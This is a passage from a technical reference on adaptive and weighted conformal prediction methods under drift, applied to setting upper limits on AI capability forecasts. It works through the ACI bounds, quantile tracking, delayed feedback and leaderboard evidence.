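| number covered − (1 − α)L | / √L.

If this value exceeds a threshold σ for any starting point, the algorithm flags drift. Dividing by √L makes short and long stretches comparable, because the random variation in the number of misses grows with the square root of the stretch's length. The algorithm tries every starting point because a stretch with too many misses can cancel an earlier stretch with too few.

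Liang and colleagues measure success by regret, the sum of the expected absolute gaps between actual and target coverage at every step. For each step, they use the coverage of the limit in force, given all the past data. This is stricter than average coverage. With a 90% target, a band that covers 100% of models in one year and 80% in the next averages 90%, but its regret grows by 0.1 with every release. They show that an algorithm that always outputs either everything or nothing can have perfect average coverage, although its regret is at least αT after T steps.

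Their bound assumes that the forecast comes from separate data, the observations are independent and the residuals have a continuous distribution. It doesn't require knowing the drift in advance. If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T steps, regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For gradual drift the bound is √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the changes from each step to the next, each measured as the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. No algorithm that sets its margin from past residuals can do better in the worst case, apart from such factors.

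That result is strong for long series in which change is rare. Under steady drift, however, V grows in proportion to T. In the running example, V rises by 0.079 per release, so the second term of the bound is about 0.43T (calculated for this reference). The bound then no longer guarantees that regret per release shrinks as the series gets longer.

The detector also needs far more data than frontier releases provide. For a 90% target, L consecutive misses give the detector a value of 0.9√L. Exceeding the threshold of 4 used in the experiments takes 20 consecutive misses, or two years of releases. The threshold in the theorem starts at 28 and rises over time, and exceeding even 28 takes 986 consecutive misses (both counts calculated for this reference). The experiments ran for 10,000 steps. In the one with a steadily rising average, the average rose by 0.004 standard deviations of the noise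 per step, about a fiftieth of the rise per release in the running example. In that experiment, DriftOCP's regret was about as low as that of the best-tuned version of its competitor, a method based on feedback.

A forecaster could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, but would still have too few observations just after a reset to set a reliable margin. DriftOCP keeps the old margin for the first three observations, then sets the next margin from those three alone. If that margin is the highest of the three residuals, it covers only 75% of new models, even without further drift. A forecaster who wants a finite limit with a 90% guarantee has to wait for nine models released after the change.

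A second version of the algorithm also updates the forecast. It trains on all earlier data but calibrates only on the preceding round. One advantage for capability data is that old models can still help estimate how scores rise with compute, even when their residuals are too old to set a margin.

### Counting misses

The simplest way to notice a failing band is to count how often models exceed its upper limit. If a 90% limit is valid and releases are independent, three or more of ten releases will exceed it about 7% of the time. The next table compares several alarm rules, using probabilities calculated for this reference from the binomial distribution.

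| Alarm after ten releases if there are | True miss rate 10% (false alarm) | True miss rate 28% | True miss rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more misses | 26% | 82% | 99% |
| 3 or more misses | 7% | 56% | 95% |
| 4 or more misses | 1% | 30% | 83% |

The middle column roughly describes the nine-model window in the running example, where misses are not quite independent because each one raises the limit. Over a full year of releases, the three-miss rule detects the problem only slightly more than half the time, so a user could easily mistake a band with 72% coverage for a valid one.

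Failure is easier to detect when nobody updates the limit, but detection still comes late. In the running example, the chance that a third miss has occurred first exceeds one half at the eighth release, when the limit covers only 38% of new models.

Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A forecaster who applies the three-miss rule to a valid band once a year has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in five years, and a higher chance if they check after every release.

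### Conformal test martingales

Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed a test that forecasters can check after every release. The test is a bet against exchangeability. The forecaster starts with an imaginary capital of 1. After each release, they find u, the share of earlier residuals that the new one exceeds, and multiply the capital by a payoff that depends on u. One simple payoff is 2u, which doubles the capital if the new residual is the highest so far, leaves it unchanged at the median and halves it at the 25th percentile.

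If the models are exchangeable, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier values were. With few models, a random number smooths out the steps between ranks. The average payoff is then 1, so the bet is fair. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, and this one is a conformal test martingale because it uses the ranks from conformal prediction.

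If exchangeability holds, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the forecaster checks after every release forever. Reaching 20 is strong evidence that exchangeability has failed. The payoff can be any non-negative function that averages 1 under exchangeability, as long as the forecaster chooses it before seeing the result. The choice affects how fast the capital grows under drift but not the 1-in-20 limit on false alarms.

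Ranks also provide more information than a count of misses, since a run of models at the 85th percentile counts as evidence even if none exceeds the limit. In the running example, with a large calibration set from before the drift, the average logarithm of the capital passes ln 20 at the tenth release, after a year. This is two releases later than the third miss typically occurs, but the protection against false alarms lasts indefinitely. A sudden jump of two standard deviations is detected after five or six releases (both detection times were calculated for this reference).

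With the 2u payoff, ten releases without drift typically reduce the gambler's capital to about a twentieth of what it was, and drift that begins afterwards takes about 15 releases to detect instead of 10. Restarting the bet from time to time fixes this, but then the lifetime limit on false alarms no longer holds. The test also can't identify what caused an alarm, because a revised index, a change in which laboratories release models, and real algorithmic progress can all produce the same run of high ranks.

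### Detecting a faster trend

When a forecast includes a good trend term, steady progress no longer makes the band invalid, but a change of pace still can. To detect acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two connected straight lines to the capability scores of frontier models, choose the break between them from the data, and raise an alarm if the later slope is at least a certain multiple of the earlier one.

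They tested it on simulated benchmark scores. When the pace of all models doubled and the noise was moderate, the detector found the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

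Two to three months is fast compared with the other methods. In the running example, if the true rate of progress suddenly doubles, a trend term that had been correct still leaves 78% coverage after three months. But when Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the detector raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof on its own. If a real doubling occurred in one period out of five and the detector caught every one, only 40% of its alarms would be correct (calculated for this reference).

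On the real data, the rule would have made the opposite error. The ratio of the slopes for the April 2024 break was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so applied strictly, the rule would have missed the largest known change of pace in the series.

Since many alarms will be false, the response to an alarm should do little harm when nothing has changed. Discarding the old residuals leaves the forecaster without a finite 90% limit for nine releases. Doubling the trend term instead keeps the limit finite. In the running example, if the alarm was false, that limit is about 0.3 units too high after a year.

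## Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts which quantile of past models' residuals sets the margin, whereas a rolling window adjusts the set of models. ACI raises the quantile after each miss and lowers it slightly after each hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved that ACI's long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, including steady drift and sudden jumps. None of the weighted or rolling methods has so broad a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the average over many releases, and ACI achieves that average partly by producing uninformative bands.

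Worked numbers below that have no named source are calculations made for this reference.

### The update

The target miss rate α stays fixed, at 0.1 for a 90% limit. ACI keeps a second number, the working level α(t), and uses it in place of α when it sets the limit for release t. Let err(t) be 1 if the new model exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The level for the next release is then

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

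where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so it takes nine hits to cancel one miss.

Suppose a forecaster uses a rolling window of 30 past models and starts at α(1) = 0.1. The margin is the ⌈(1 − α(t)) × 31⌉-th smallest residual in the window.

1. At a level of 0.1 the rank is 28, so the margin is the third-highest residual.
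2. A miss lowers the level to 0.055. The rank is now 30, the highest residual.
3. A second miss lowers the level to 0.01. The rank is 31, which doesn't exist, so the limit is infinite.
4. No model can exceed an infinite limit, so the level climbs through 0.015, 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03. At 0.035 the limit is finite again.

Two misses in a row therefore lead to five uninformative bands, which last half a year at ten releases a year.

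The sign of the correction is easy to get wrong. Before version 0.4.0, the ACI function in Coverdale's *predictset* (2026), an R package of conformal methods, added γ(err(t) − α) instead of γ(α − err(t)), so each miss made the next band narrower. On a test where the spread of the data changed, this cut coverage to 0.605 against a target of 0.90, according to the project page, which has instructions to rerun affected analyses. predictset's *Changelog* (2026) lists the ACI function as new in version 0.2.0 and dates the public release of version 0.3.0 to March 19. Coverdale published the corrected version on September 8, 2026, so the faulty function was available for almost six months.

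With capability data, a user could easily mistake such an error for fast algorithmic progress, because both produce too many misses. A simple check is to enter a miss, keep the calibration residuals fixed, and confirm that the next limit is no lower than the last.

### The guarantee and its proof

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T releases the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

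where α₁ is the starting level. The proof is short and makes no assumption about how the scores arise.

1. When the level is below 0, the limit is infinite. The next model can't miss, so the level rises.
2. When the level is above 1, the band is empty. The next model must miss, so the level falls.
3. A single update changes the level by less than γ. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
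4. Adding up all T updates gives α(T+1) = α₁ + γT(α − average miss rate). Rearranged, this is: average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α(T+1)) / (γT).
5. By step 3, the numerator on the right can't be larger than α₁ + γ or lower than −(1 − α₁ + γ). The larger of the two distances gives the bound.

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T. After 20 releases it allows a gap of 95 percentage points, which makes it almost uninformative. The bound falls to five points after 380 releases, or 38 years at ten releases a year.

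Most of that allowance is for too few misses, which is the less worrying error for an upper limit. For too many misses, the allowance from step 5 is (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 3/T with these settings. In 20 releases, ACI can miss at most four times however bad the forecast is, compared with two at the target rate. This guarantee is surprisingly strong for so little data, and it holds only because ACI stops making finite predictions after a few misses.

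Assuming mild drift doesn't tighten the bound much. Gibbs and Candès consider an idealised case in which some fixed level α* would give exactly the target miss rate. After a large number T of releases, the gap between the actual and target miss rates is then close to |α₁ − α*|/(γT), because each excess miss moves the level by γ and the level has to move from α₁ to α*. Since α* could be anywhere between 0 and 1, they regard their bound as roughly tight for the initial period.

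### Infinite limits make up the count

*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that the proof uses no property of conformal prediction. Even random bands satisfy the guarantee, as long as they cover everything at levels of 0 or below and nothing at levels of 1 or above. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" as a baseline for the same reason. For a 90% target, it issues nine infinite bands and one empty band in every ten, which gives exactly 90% coverage at the end of each cycle without using the data.

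Drift pushes ACI towards issuing infinite limits. However many past models the window holds, the highest finite limit ACI can set is the forecast plus the highest past residual. In the running example with a compute-only forecast, new models exceed that limit about 28% of the time. To bring the overall miss rate down to 10%, only about 0.10/0.28, or 36%, of the limits can be finite. The other 64% must be infinite, which makes them uninformative. If the forecast includes a trend term that is too slow by 0.06 units a year, new models exceed the highest finite limit from a nine-model window about 13% of the time, and about a quarter of the limits have to be infinite.

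A large calibration set from before the drift contains more high residuals to choose from, but it soon becomes too small. Six months after calibration, a valid 90% limit in the running example requires the 98.8th percentile of the old residuals, which takes at least 86 old models. After a year, a valid limit requires about 1,800 old models.

The average miss rate also doesn't determine when the misses happen. Every hit raises the level, so a quiet period shrinks the margin. After 20 hits in a row, the level in the 30-model example is 0.2 and the margin is only the sixth-highest residual. If a breakthrough then puts every new model above the old range, four in a row can miss before the limit becomes infinite. All four misses would be models that use the breakthrough, even though four misses in 24 releases looks tolerable as an average.

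A user of ACI should therefore ask for the share of limits that were finite and the miss rate among those, as well as the coverage.

### The step size

With a larger γ, the level adapts faster but swings more. Gibbs and Candès found that the best γ is proportional to the square root of the change in the ideal level from one step to the next, a change that nobody knows in practice. They used γ = 0.005 to predict stock price volatility, with a calibration window of 1,250 trading days. A fixed level clearly failed for the four stocks they display, while ACI's coverage over any 500 days stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. One of the four was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

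That is good evidence for ACI on daily data, but at ten frontier releases a year, 500 releases take 50 years. With γ at 0.005 and 30 past models, a breakthrough could cause 16 misses in a row, over more than a year and a half, before the limit became infinite. Raising γ shortens such runs but makes the bands uninformative sooner. No value of γ avoids both problems, because ten results a year are too few to show where the 90th percentile has moved.

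### Tracking the margin directly

ACI's infinite limits come from working with ranks. A forecaster can apply the same correction to the margin q itself:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

The step η is in units of the capability score. With η = 0.15 and a 90% target, a miss raises the margin by 0.135 units and a hit lowers it by 0.015. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call this quantile tracking. It needs no minimum number of past models, and the limit stays finite after any finite run of misses.

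Under steady drift, however, its miss rate never returns to the target. Suppose that residuals rise by d per release for good.

1. If the margin falls so far behind that every model misses, it rises by η(1 − α) per release. As long as this is more than d, the margin gains on the residuals.
2. If the margin gets so far ahead that every model hits, it falls.
3. The gap between margin and residuals therefore stays within a limited range, and over a long period the margin must rise by d per release on average.
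4. With a long-run miss rate of m, the update raises the margin by η(m − α) per release on average. Setting this equal to d gives

m = α + d/η.

The margin can rise only through excess misses, each of which adds η. In the running example d is 0.0297 units, so with η = 0.15 the miss rate settles at 0.1 + d/η = 0.298, or about 30%, close to the nine-model window's 28%.

| Step η | Rise after a miss | Long-run miss rate, compute-only forecast | Long-run miss rate, trend term too slow by 0.06 units a year |
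|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.027 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 69% | 22% |
| 0.15 | 0.135 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 15% | 11% |

At η = 0.03, the margin rises by less than the drift even when every model misses, so it never catches up with the drift. At the largest step size in the table, one miss raises the limit as much as a 25-fold increase in compute would. A fairly accurate trend term helps more than either extreme step size, because a moderate step is then enough.

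Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani usually set η to a tenth of the highest recent residual. In the running example, η starts at about 0.03, which is too small. It grows as the residuals rise, but after a year it is only about 0.06, and at that value the formula gives a miss rate of about 60%.

They also prove that if every residual lies between −b and b, the tracker's average miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target. This doesn't rule out a permanent 30% miss rate when residuals keep rising, because b has to cover every residual up to release T. If residuals rise by d per release, b must be at least dT plus a constant. The bound then becomes d/η plus a term that shrinks with T, which allows exactly the shortfall derived above.

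On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, residuals can't rise forever, so the miss rate eventually returns to the target. By then most models are near the maximum score, so an upper limit on their scores is not very informative. A capability index has no maximum, so residuals can keep rising.

ACI is a special case of the same tracker, applied to ranks instead of residuals. Ranks stay between 0 and 1 however far the residuals rise, so ACI's guarantee holds under permanent drift. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani compared the two methods on daily returns of Amazon stock. With large steps, both kept coverage very close to 90%, but ACI did so by frequently issuing infinite bands. A forecaster who expects drift has to choose between finite bands that fail too often and bands that are valid on average but often infinite and therefore uninformative.

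### Adding an integral term or a forecast

Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani developed from the tracker, borrows its name and structure from engineering. A PID controller, such as a thermostat, corrects a system in response to its current error (the proportional part), its accumulated error (integral) and the direction in which the error is moving (derivative). Here the tracker is the proportional part. The integral part responds to the excess misses so far,

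E(t) = (err(1) − α) + … + (err(t) − α),

and a forecast of the next residual takes the place of the derivative.

Simply adding a multiple of E(t) to the margin would achieve little. The tracker's margin is already its starting value plus η times E(t), so an extra term K × E(t) only raises the step from η to η + K. The integral term therefore has to be nonlinear. The usual choice is

K × tan( E(t) × ln t / (t × C) )

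where K sets the strength of the correction and C how soon it becomes extreme. The tangent stays small while E(t) is small, then climbs steeply. Once its argument reaches π/2, the method treats it as infinite. With this term the long-run average approaches the target for any sequence of residuals, even one that rises forever, but the guarantee again depends on infinite limits.

C determines how soon infinite limits appear. With C = 1, the guarantee after 20 releases allows a gap of up to 57 percentage points. With C = 0.1, the gap is at most 10 points, but two misses in the first ten releases are enough to make the next limit infinite. A valid 90% limit would miss at least twice in ten releases 26% of the time.

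In a test on Google's stock price, with a deliberately small η, the integral term kept coverage steady for most of the series. Coverage began to swing towards the end, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani partly attribute to E(t) counting errors from the whole history. They suggest summing errors over a recent window instead. For capability bands, 30 releases without a miss would leave a whole-history total three misses below target, and the controller would then react weakly to the first failures after a breakthrough. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers with different settings, because no single setting suits both calm periods and sudden changes.

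The residual forecast, or scorecaster, addresses drift more directly. If the forecaster adds an expected rise of g per release to the tracker's update, the long-run miss rate becomes α + (d − g)/η. If g equals d, the shortfall disappears. Otherwise, the tracker has to correct only the error in g. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani saw a large improvement on electricity demand, where a neural network forecast a whole day at once and left a daily pattern in its errors. They expect gains of that size only when the base forecast is imperfect. A capability forecaster can usually refit the scaling curve instead, which corrects the trend in the base forecast itself.

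### Several step sizes at once

Dynamically-tuned ACI, or DtACI, avoids the choice of a single γ. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of ACI side by side, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, the method does the following:

1. Find β, the highest level at which the limit would still have held.
2. Give each copy a loss. For a 90% target, a level above β costs 0.9 times the distance, because the limit was too low. A level below β costs 0.1 times the distance.
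3. Reduce the weight of each copy according to its loss, then share a small part of the total weight equally, so that no copy drops out for good.
4. Use the weighted average of the eight levels for the next limit.

Copies with small steps do best and gain weight when change is slow, while copies with large steps get most of the weight after a jump. In simulations with sudden shifts of varying size, DtACI adjusted faster than AgACI, an earlier method that also combines several step sizes but counts its whole history about equally. DtACI did slightly worse on stable data.

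Over any stretch of L releases, DtACI's average loss exceeds that of the ideal sequence of levels by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly like √(ln L / L), and the other grows with how much the ideal level changes per release. This local guarantee is more relevant to a breakthrough than a bound on the average since the start. But Gibbs and Candès tuned the method for stretches of 500 observations, and the bound's constants are large. For a year of ten releases, the bound on the excess loss is above 5 even without drift, although the loss can't exceed 0.9 for levels between 0 and 1. The bound falls below 0.9 only for stretches of more than 300 releases.

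With constant settings, DtACI's average miss rate can also stay slightly off target in the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove exact convergence only for a version that gradually gives older data more influence, which they advise against when the speed of change may vary. They also address the criticism that ordinary ACI can reach its target average by swinging between limits that are too low and too high, without ever finding the right level. They found no such swings in their tests of DtACI.

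### Steps that shrink

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that those swings never end with a fixed step. Even on perfectly stable data, the margin tracker issues infinitely many bands that cover everything and infinitely many that cover nothing. If the step shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, the margin converges to the correct quantile and coverage settles at the target for each release, not just on average. The bound on the long-run coverage gap still holds for any sequence of bounded scores, but it shrinks more slowly.

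Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found where the two goals begin to conflict. Over 1,000 releases, the number of misses from a perfect 90% limit varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5. ACI with γ = 0.05 never allows more than three more misses than expected, so sooner or later it has to overrule a limit that was right. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can keep its long-run gap within a multiple of 1/√T on every sequence and still do about as well as split conformal prediction on stable data. Any tighter guarantee reduces accuracy, and fixed-step ACI's guarantee is tighter, shrinking as 1/T. Their proposed method uses the ordinary split conformal limit and overrides it only when the guarantee is about to be broken.

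Shrinking steps are harmful under steady drift. If η starts at 0.15 in the running example and shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.6), then from the 13th release on, the margin grows more slowly than the drift even if every forecast misses. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates allow the forecaster to reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift, and their guarantee holds as long as resets are rare enough. Algorithmic progress gives the forecaster a reason to reset at almost every release, and resetting that often amounts to using a fixed step.

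### When results arrive late

All these methods assume that the forecaster knows the last result before setting the next limit, but a provider that has to estimate a model's capabilities a year before release won't have that result yet. At ten releases a year, about ten forecasts are outstanding at any time, and a breakthrough can invalidate all of them before the first result comes in.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that ACI with a delay of τ releases splits into τ separate, interleaved ACI sequences. With τ = 10, ACI uses the result for release 1 to adjust the level for release 11, the result for release 11 to adjust the level for release 21, and so on. Each sequence updates once a year. If the ordinary bound applies to each sequence, the overall bound grows from 19/T to 190/T and takes 3,800 releases to fall to five percentage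 points. With 30 past models, a breakthrough that puts every new model above the old range could cause 20 misses in a row, two from each sequence. The limits for the next 50 releases, or five years, would then be infinite.

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) gives a milder result for a related method, in which the constants in the long-run bound grow linearly but slowly with the longest delay. With a step size of 0.01, the numerator of the upper bound rises from about 0.12 for a delay of one period to 0.16 for a delay of five.

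Delays do more harm when old results stop being informative sooner. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by how long the dependence in the residuals takes to fade. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors gradually returned to their average, but less well when the spread of the errors changed in bursts or the series switched between regimes. Algorithmic progress fits none of these patterns, because old residuals steadily lose relevance and don't regain it. In the running example, a result that arrives a year late comes from a distribution two standard deviations below the current one.

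A forecaster can also keep a single margin and update it as each result arrives, as in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024). For forecasts made h releases ahead, the delay adds only h/n to the bound on the long-run gap, where n is the number of forecasts with known results. With h = 10 and 20 results, this is still 50 percentage points, but it is much better than keeping ten separate sequences. Under steady drift, the long-run miss rate is again α + d/η, because the margin still has to rise by d per release.

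The drawback is that the margin can overshoot. Suppose there is no steady drift, and residuals in the running example suddenly jump by 0.3 units. The next ten results are all compared with limits set before the jump, and about 7.6 of them will be misses. With η = 0.15, these results raise the margin by about 1 unit, more than three times the jump. The margin then falls by only 0.015 units per hit, so it takes more than four years to come back down.

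Wang and Hyndman tested several methods on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, forecast up to seven days ahead. ACI, split conformal prediction and weighted conformal prediction covered too few days in many periods after September 2014. A version of PID control adapted for delayed results largely avoided this, but its intervals were wider. Another version, which also used the correlation between forecast errors at different horizons, had similar coverage, and its seven-day intervals were 22% narrower.

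### ACI on hourly scores of AI agents

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applies ACI to AgentPulse, a system that scores 50 AI agents every hour, with forecasts of each agent's score one to 72 hours ahead. After a new release of Windsurf, a coding agent, the ACI intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to their earlier width over 48 hours. Split conformal intervals kept the same width, and their coverage dropped. In stable periods, the ACI intervals were 8% wider than the split conformal ones.

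A capability forecaster would want this behaviour, but the data are very different. The 48 hours contain 48 hourly scores, while a forecaster would need almost five years to collect as many results at ten releases a year. AgentPulse also forecasts an existing agent's score from that agent's latest score, so it never has to predict an unseen model's score from its training compute.

Only part of the score measures capability. Benchmarks make up 35%, and an agent with no result on a benchmark gets a neutral value of 0.5. The rest comes from adoption measures such as downloads and GitHub stars (25%), the tone of online comments (20%) and developer community activity (20%). The score can jump after a release and then fall back as the excitement fades. For 42 of the 50 agents, a statistical test favoured scores that return to an average over scores that wander without limit, and the forecasts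 assume such a return. Algorithmic progress doesn't reverse in this way, so a capability band would have no old level to return to.

Gao and colleagues list a bounded shift as a condition for ACI to work, but the guarantee of Gibbs and Candès doesn't require one, provided that the intervals are allowed to become infinite. Average coverage hid differences between agents. With ordinary conformal intervals and an 80% target, coverage for the 15 most volatile agents averaged 64.6%. Calibrating these agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4% and made their intervals 22% wider.

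The ACI intervals also widened at weekends and on holidays, when people post less on social media. The update responds to misses whatever their cause, so the intervals can widen for reasons, such as a weekend lull, that are unrelated to what an agent can do.

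## What happens on real model releases

Open-weight models give the best real test of a capability band because researchers can download them, run every benchmark themselves, and usually estimate their training compute. Zhang and colleagues assembled the largest such record. It combines about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025, with about 2,400 models that they tested through the same pipeline. The newest of these models came out in March 2026.

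### Fitting on one period and testing on the next

For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted a 98th-percentile boundary with the formula

boundary = y₀ + L · σ(a + β log₁₀ C)

where σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the floor, L is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, and β can't be negative. The result is an S-curve that never falls as compute rises. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods: everything up to June 2024, then each of the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it.

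They also tried three other shapes. The table gives the average coverage error in percentage points, over all six benchmarks and three tests.

| Shape of the boundary | Error in the same period | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all compute levels | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| A separate score for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| S-curve | 1.8 | 2.2 |

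On average across benchmarks, the S-curve does best on later models, but a boundary that ignores compute is only 1.4 points worse. Results vary widely between benchmarks. On four that test reasoning and knowledge (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), coverage in the next period stayed within 2 points of the target. On MATH Level 5, which consists of hard competition problems, too many newer models exceeded the boundary. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

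An error of 2 points is large when the target is 98% coverage. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so even a boundary that is far too high is off by at most 2 points. Coverage of 96% means twice as many misses as intended. If scores are normally distributed, a fall from 98% to 96% in one quarter corresponds to drift of about 1.2 standard deviations a year, 60% of the rate in the running example. At that rate, a boundary that nobody updated would cover only 80% of new models after a year (calculated for this reference).

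Some of the 2,400 additional models came out a year after the leaderboard closed, so they test the old boundaries over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues report that these boundaries still lay above the best scores on most tasks, with MATH Level 5 the main exception. All the models were evaluated with the same pipeline, which rules out better elicitation by the evaluators as a source of drift. This is fairly strong evidence that drift at fixed compute is slow on some benchmarks, at least among open-weight models.

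However, a band can stay valid because scores on its benchmark have run out of room to rise, which doesn't show that algorithmic progress has stopped. For example, on an older version of the leaderboard, several boundaries rose sharply between the first two periods, and by the third every benchmark was saturated. More compute then brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

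None of these tests used a conformal method. Zhang and colleagues refitted the boundary for each period and measured coverage for the fitted curve, without adding a margin from a separate calibration set. Such a margin would probably have removed most of the error within a period, since each period has hundreds of models and a 98% limit needs only 49 for calibration. It would not have removed the error caused by changes between periods.

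The tests also avoid extrapolating in compute, because they include only models within the compute range that the two periods share. A model trained with more compute than any in the earlier period is excluded. The largest base models listed have 70 to 72 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), a 72-billion-parameter model would need 23 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (calculated for this reference), so the results probably describe models below the threshold.

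### Why mathematics drifted

Zhang and colleagues fitted another statistical model to the MATH Level 5 scores, with release date and number of parameters as inputs. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 0.03 at the earliest date in the data to 0.94 at the latest, so an upper limit based on the early models would have been far too low within a few years.

This comparison fixes a model's size but not its training compute, which developers can raise by training a small model on much more text than before. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate for 13 billion parameters rose from 0.15 to 0.52, although that benchmark's boundary was stable as a function of compute. Longer training may account for much of this rise, or the boundary may have drifted too slowly for the quarterly tests to detect.

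Post-training, the tuning that follows pre-training, is the likely source of the drift in mathematics. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so post-training adds most on the two benchmarks where the boundary moved. The compute figures leave out post-training, so scores rise at the same recorded compute when developers improve their tuning methods or spend more on them.

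Among the later models, the MATH boundary rose mainly at the high end of the compute range, with little sign of a rise at lower compute. The largest errors in the quarterly tests were also in a few bins in the middle and upper part of the range. An average over all models, or a calibration set of mostly small ones, would understate this drift. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name was an exception to the general pattern of gradual change. It scored 0.48 on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model with the same base scored 0.08, and an outlier this large would ruin a small calibration set. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why it scored so high.

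### Many entries, few base models

The leaderboard contains thousands of entries because anyone can fine-tune a published base model and submit the result. Zhang and colleagues list the base models that appear at least ten times in a period. Ten base models meet that threshold in the first period, with 436 entries in total. More than two-thirds of these come from two models, Llama 3 8B (167) and Mistral 7B (132). Llama 3 8B accounts for 633 entries over all four periods.

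Every version of a base model has the same pre-training compute in this dataset, so the 436 entries have at most ten distinct compute values to which the S-curve's four parameters can be fitted. Versions of the same base also share many strengths and weaknesses, so they aren't independent evidence about coverage. If two models with the same base had a correlation of only 0.1 in whether they exceed the boundary, the 436 entries would measure coverage about as precisely as 37 independent models. The standard error of coverage around a 98% target would then be 2.3 points (calculated for this reference), larger than the 2-point errors under discussion.

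A random split into fitting and calibration sets would make this worse, because versions of one base model would end up in both. The calibration residuals would then understate the errors on a model with a new base. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* uses a stricter test on the same leaderboards. Before predicting Llama 3 70B Instruct, for example, it removes Llama 3 70B and every model derived from it from the training data. A conformal method could similarly put all models from a family in the same set, but it would then have far fewer separate cases to calibrate on.

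Regular refitting need not use the full evaluation budget. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of it, and with as little as 5% on GPQA and MUSR, by carefully choosing which models to test. Their procedure favours models that use little of the budget and spreads them over the compute range. Such a sample suits curve fitting, but its mix of compute differs from that of new releases, so anyone reusing it for conformal calibration would have to reweight it by compute.

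### Seventeen frontier models in order of release

No published study appears to compare weighted, rolling and adaptive conformal methods on a history of AI model releases. The closest studies address related problems. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used synthetic training runs, and Bryant and Liu extrapolated within controlled experiments. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) builds conformal intervals for real models, but it fills in missing benchmark scores using the other scores in its table, which a forecaster with only a compute budget would not have. One test uses 23 benchmarks with at least 30 results each, hides ten results per benchmark and reveals 5 to 20 of the others. The intervals narrow as it reveals more.

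A small replay can at least show how the methods behave on real releases. Ho and colleagues print capability scores for 17 notable models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. All the limits and counts in this replay were calculated for this reference from those scores, with release dates from Epoch AI. The first nine models, up to OpenAI's o1, form the initial calibration set:

| Model | Release | Score |
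|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 1.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1.66 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 1.97 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |

The other eight models are the test. Each method sets a 90% upper limit on the score itself, with no forecast from compute or date. The methods are:

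- a fixed limit, set once from the first nine models;
- a rolling window of the last nine models;
- a geometric discount of 0.95 per release, applied to all past models;
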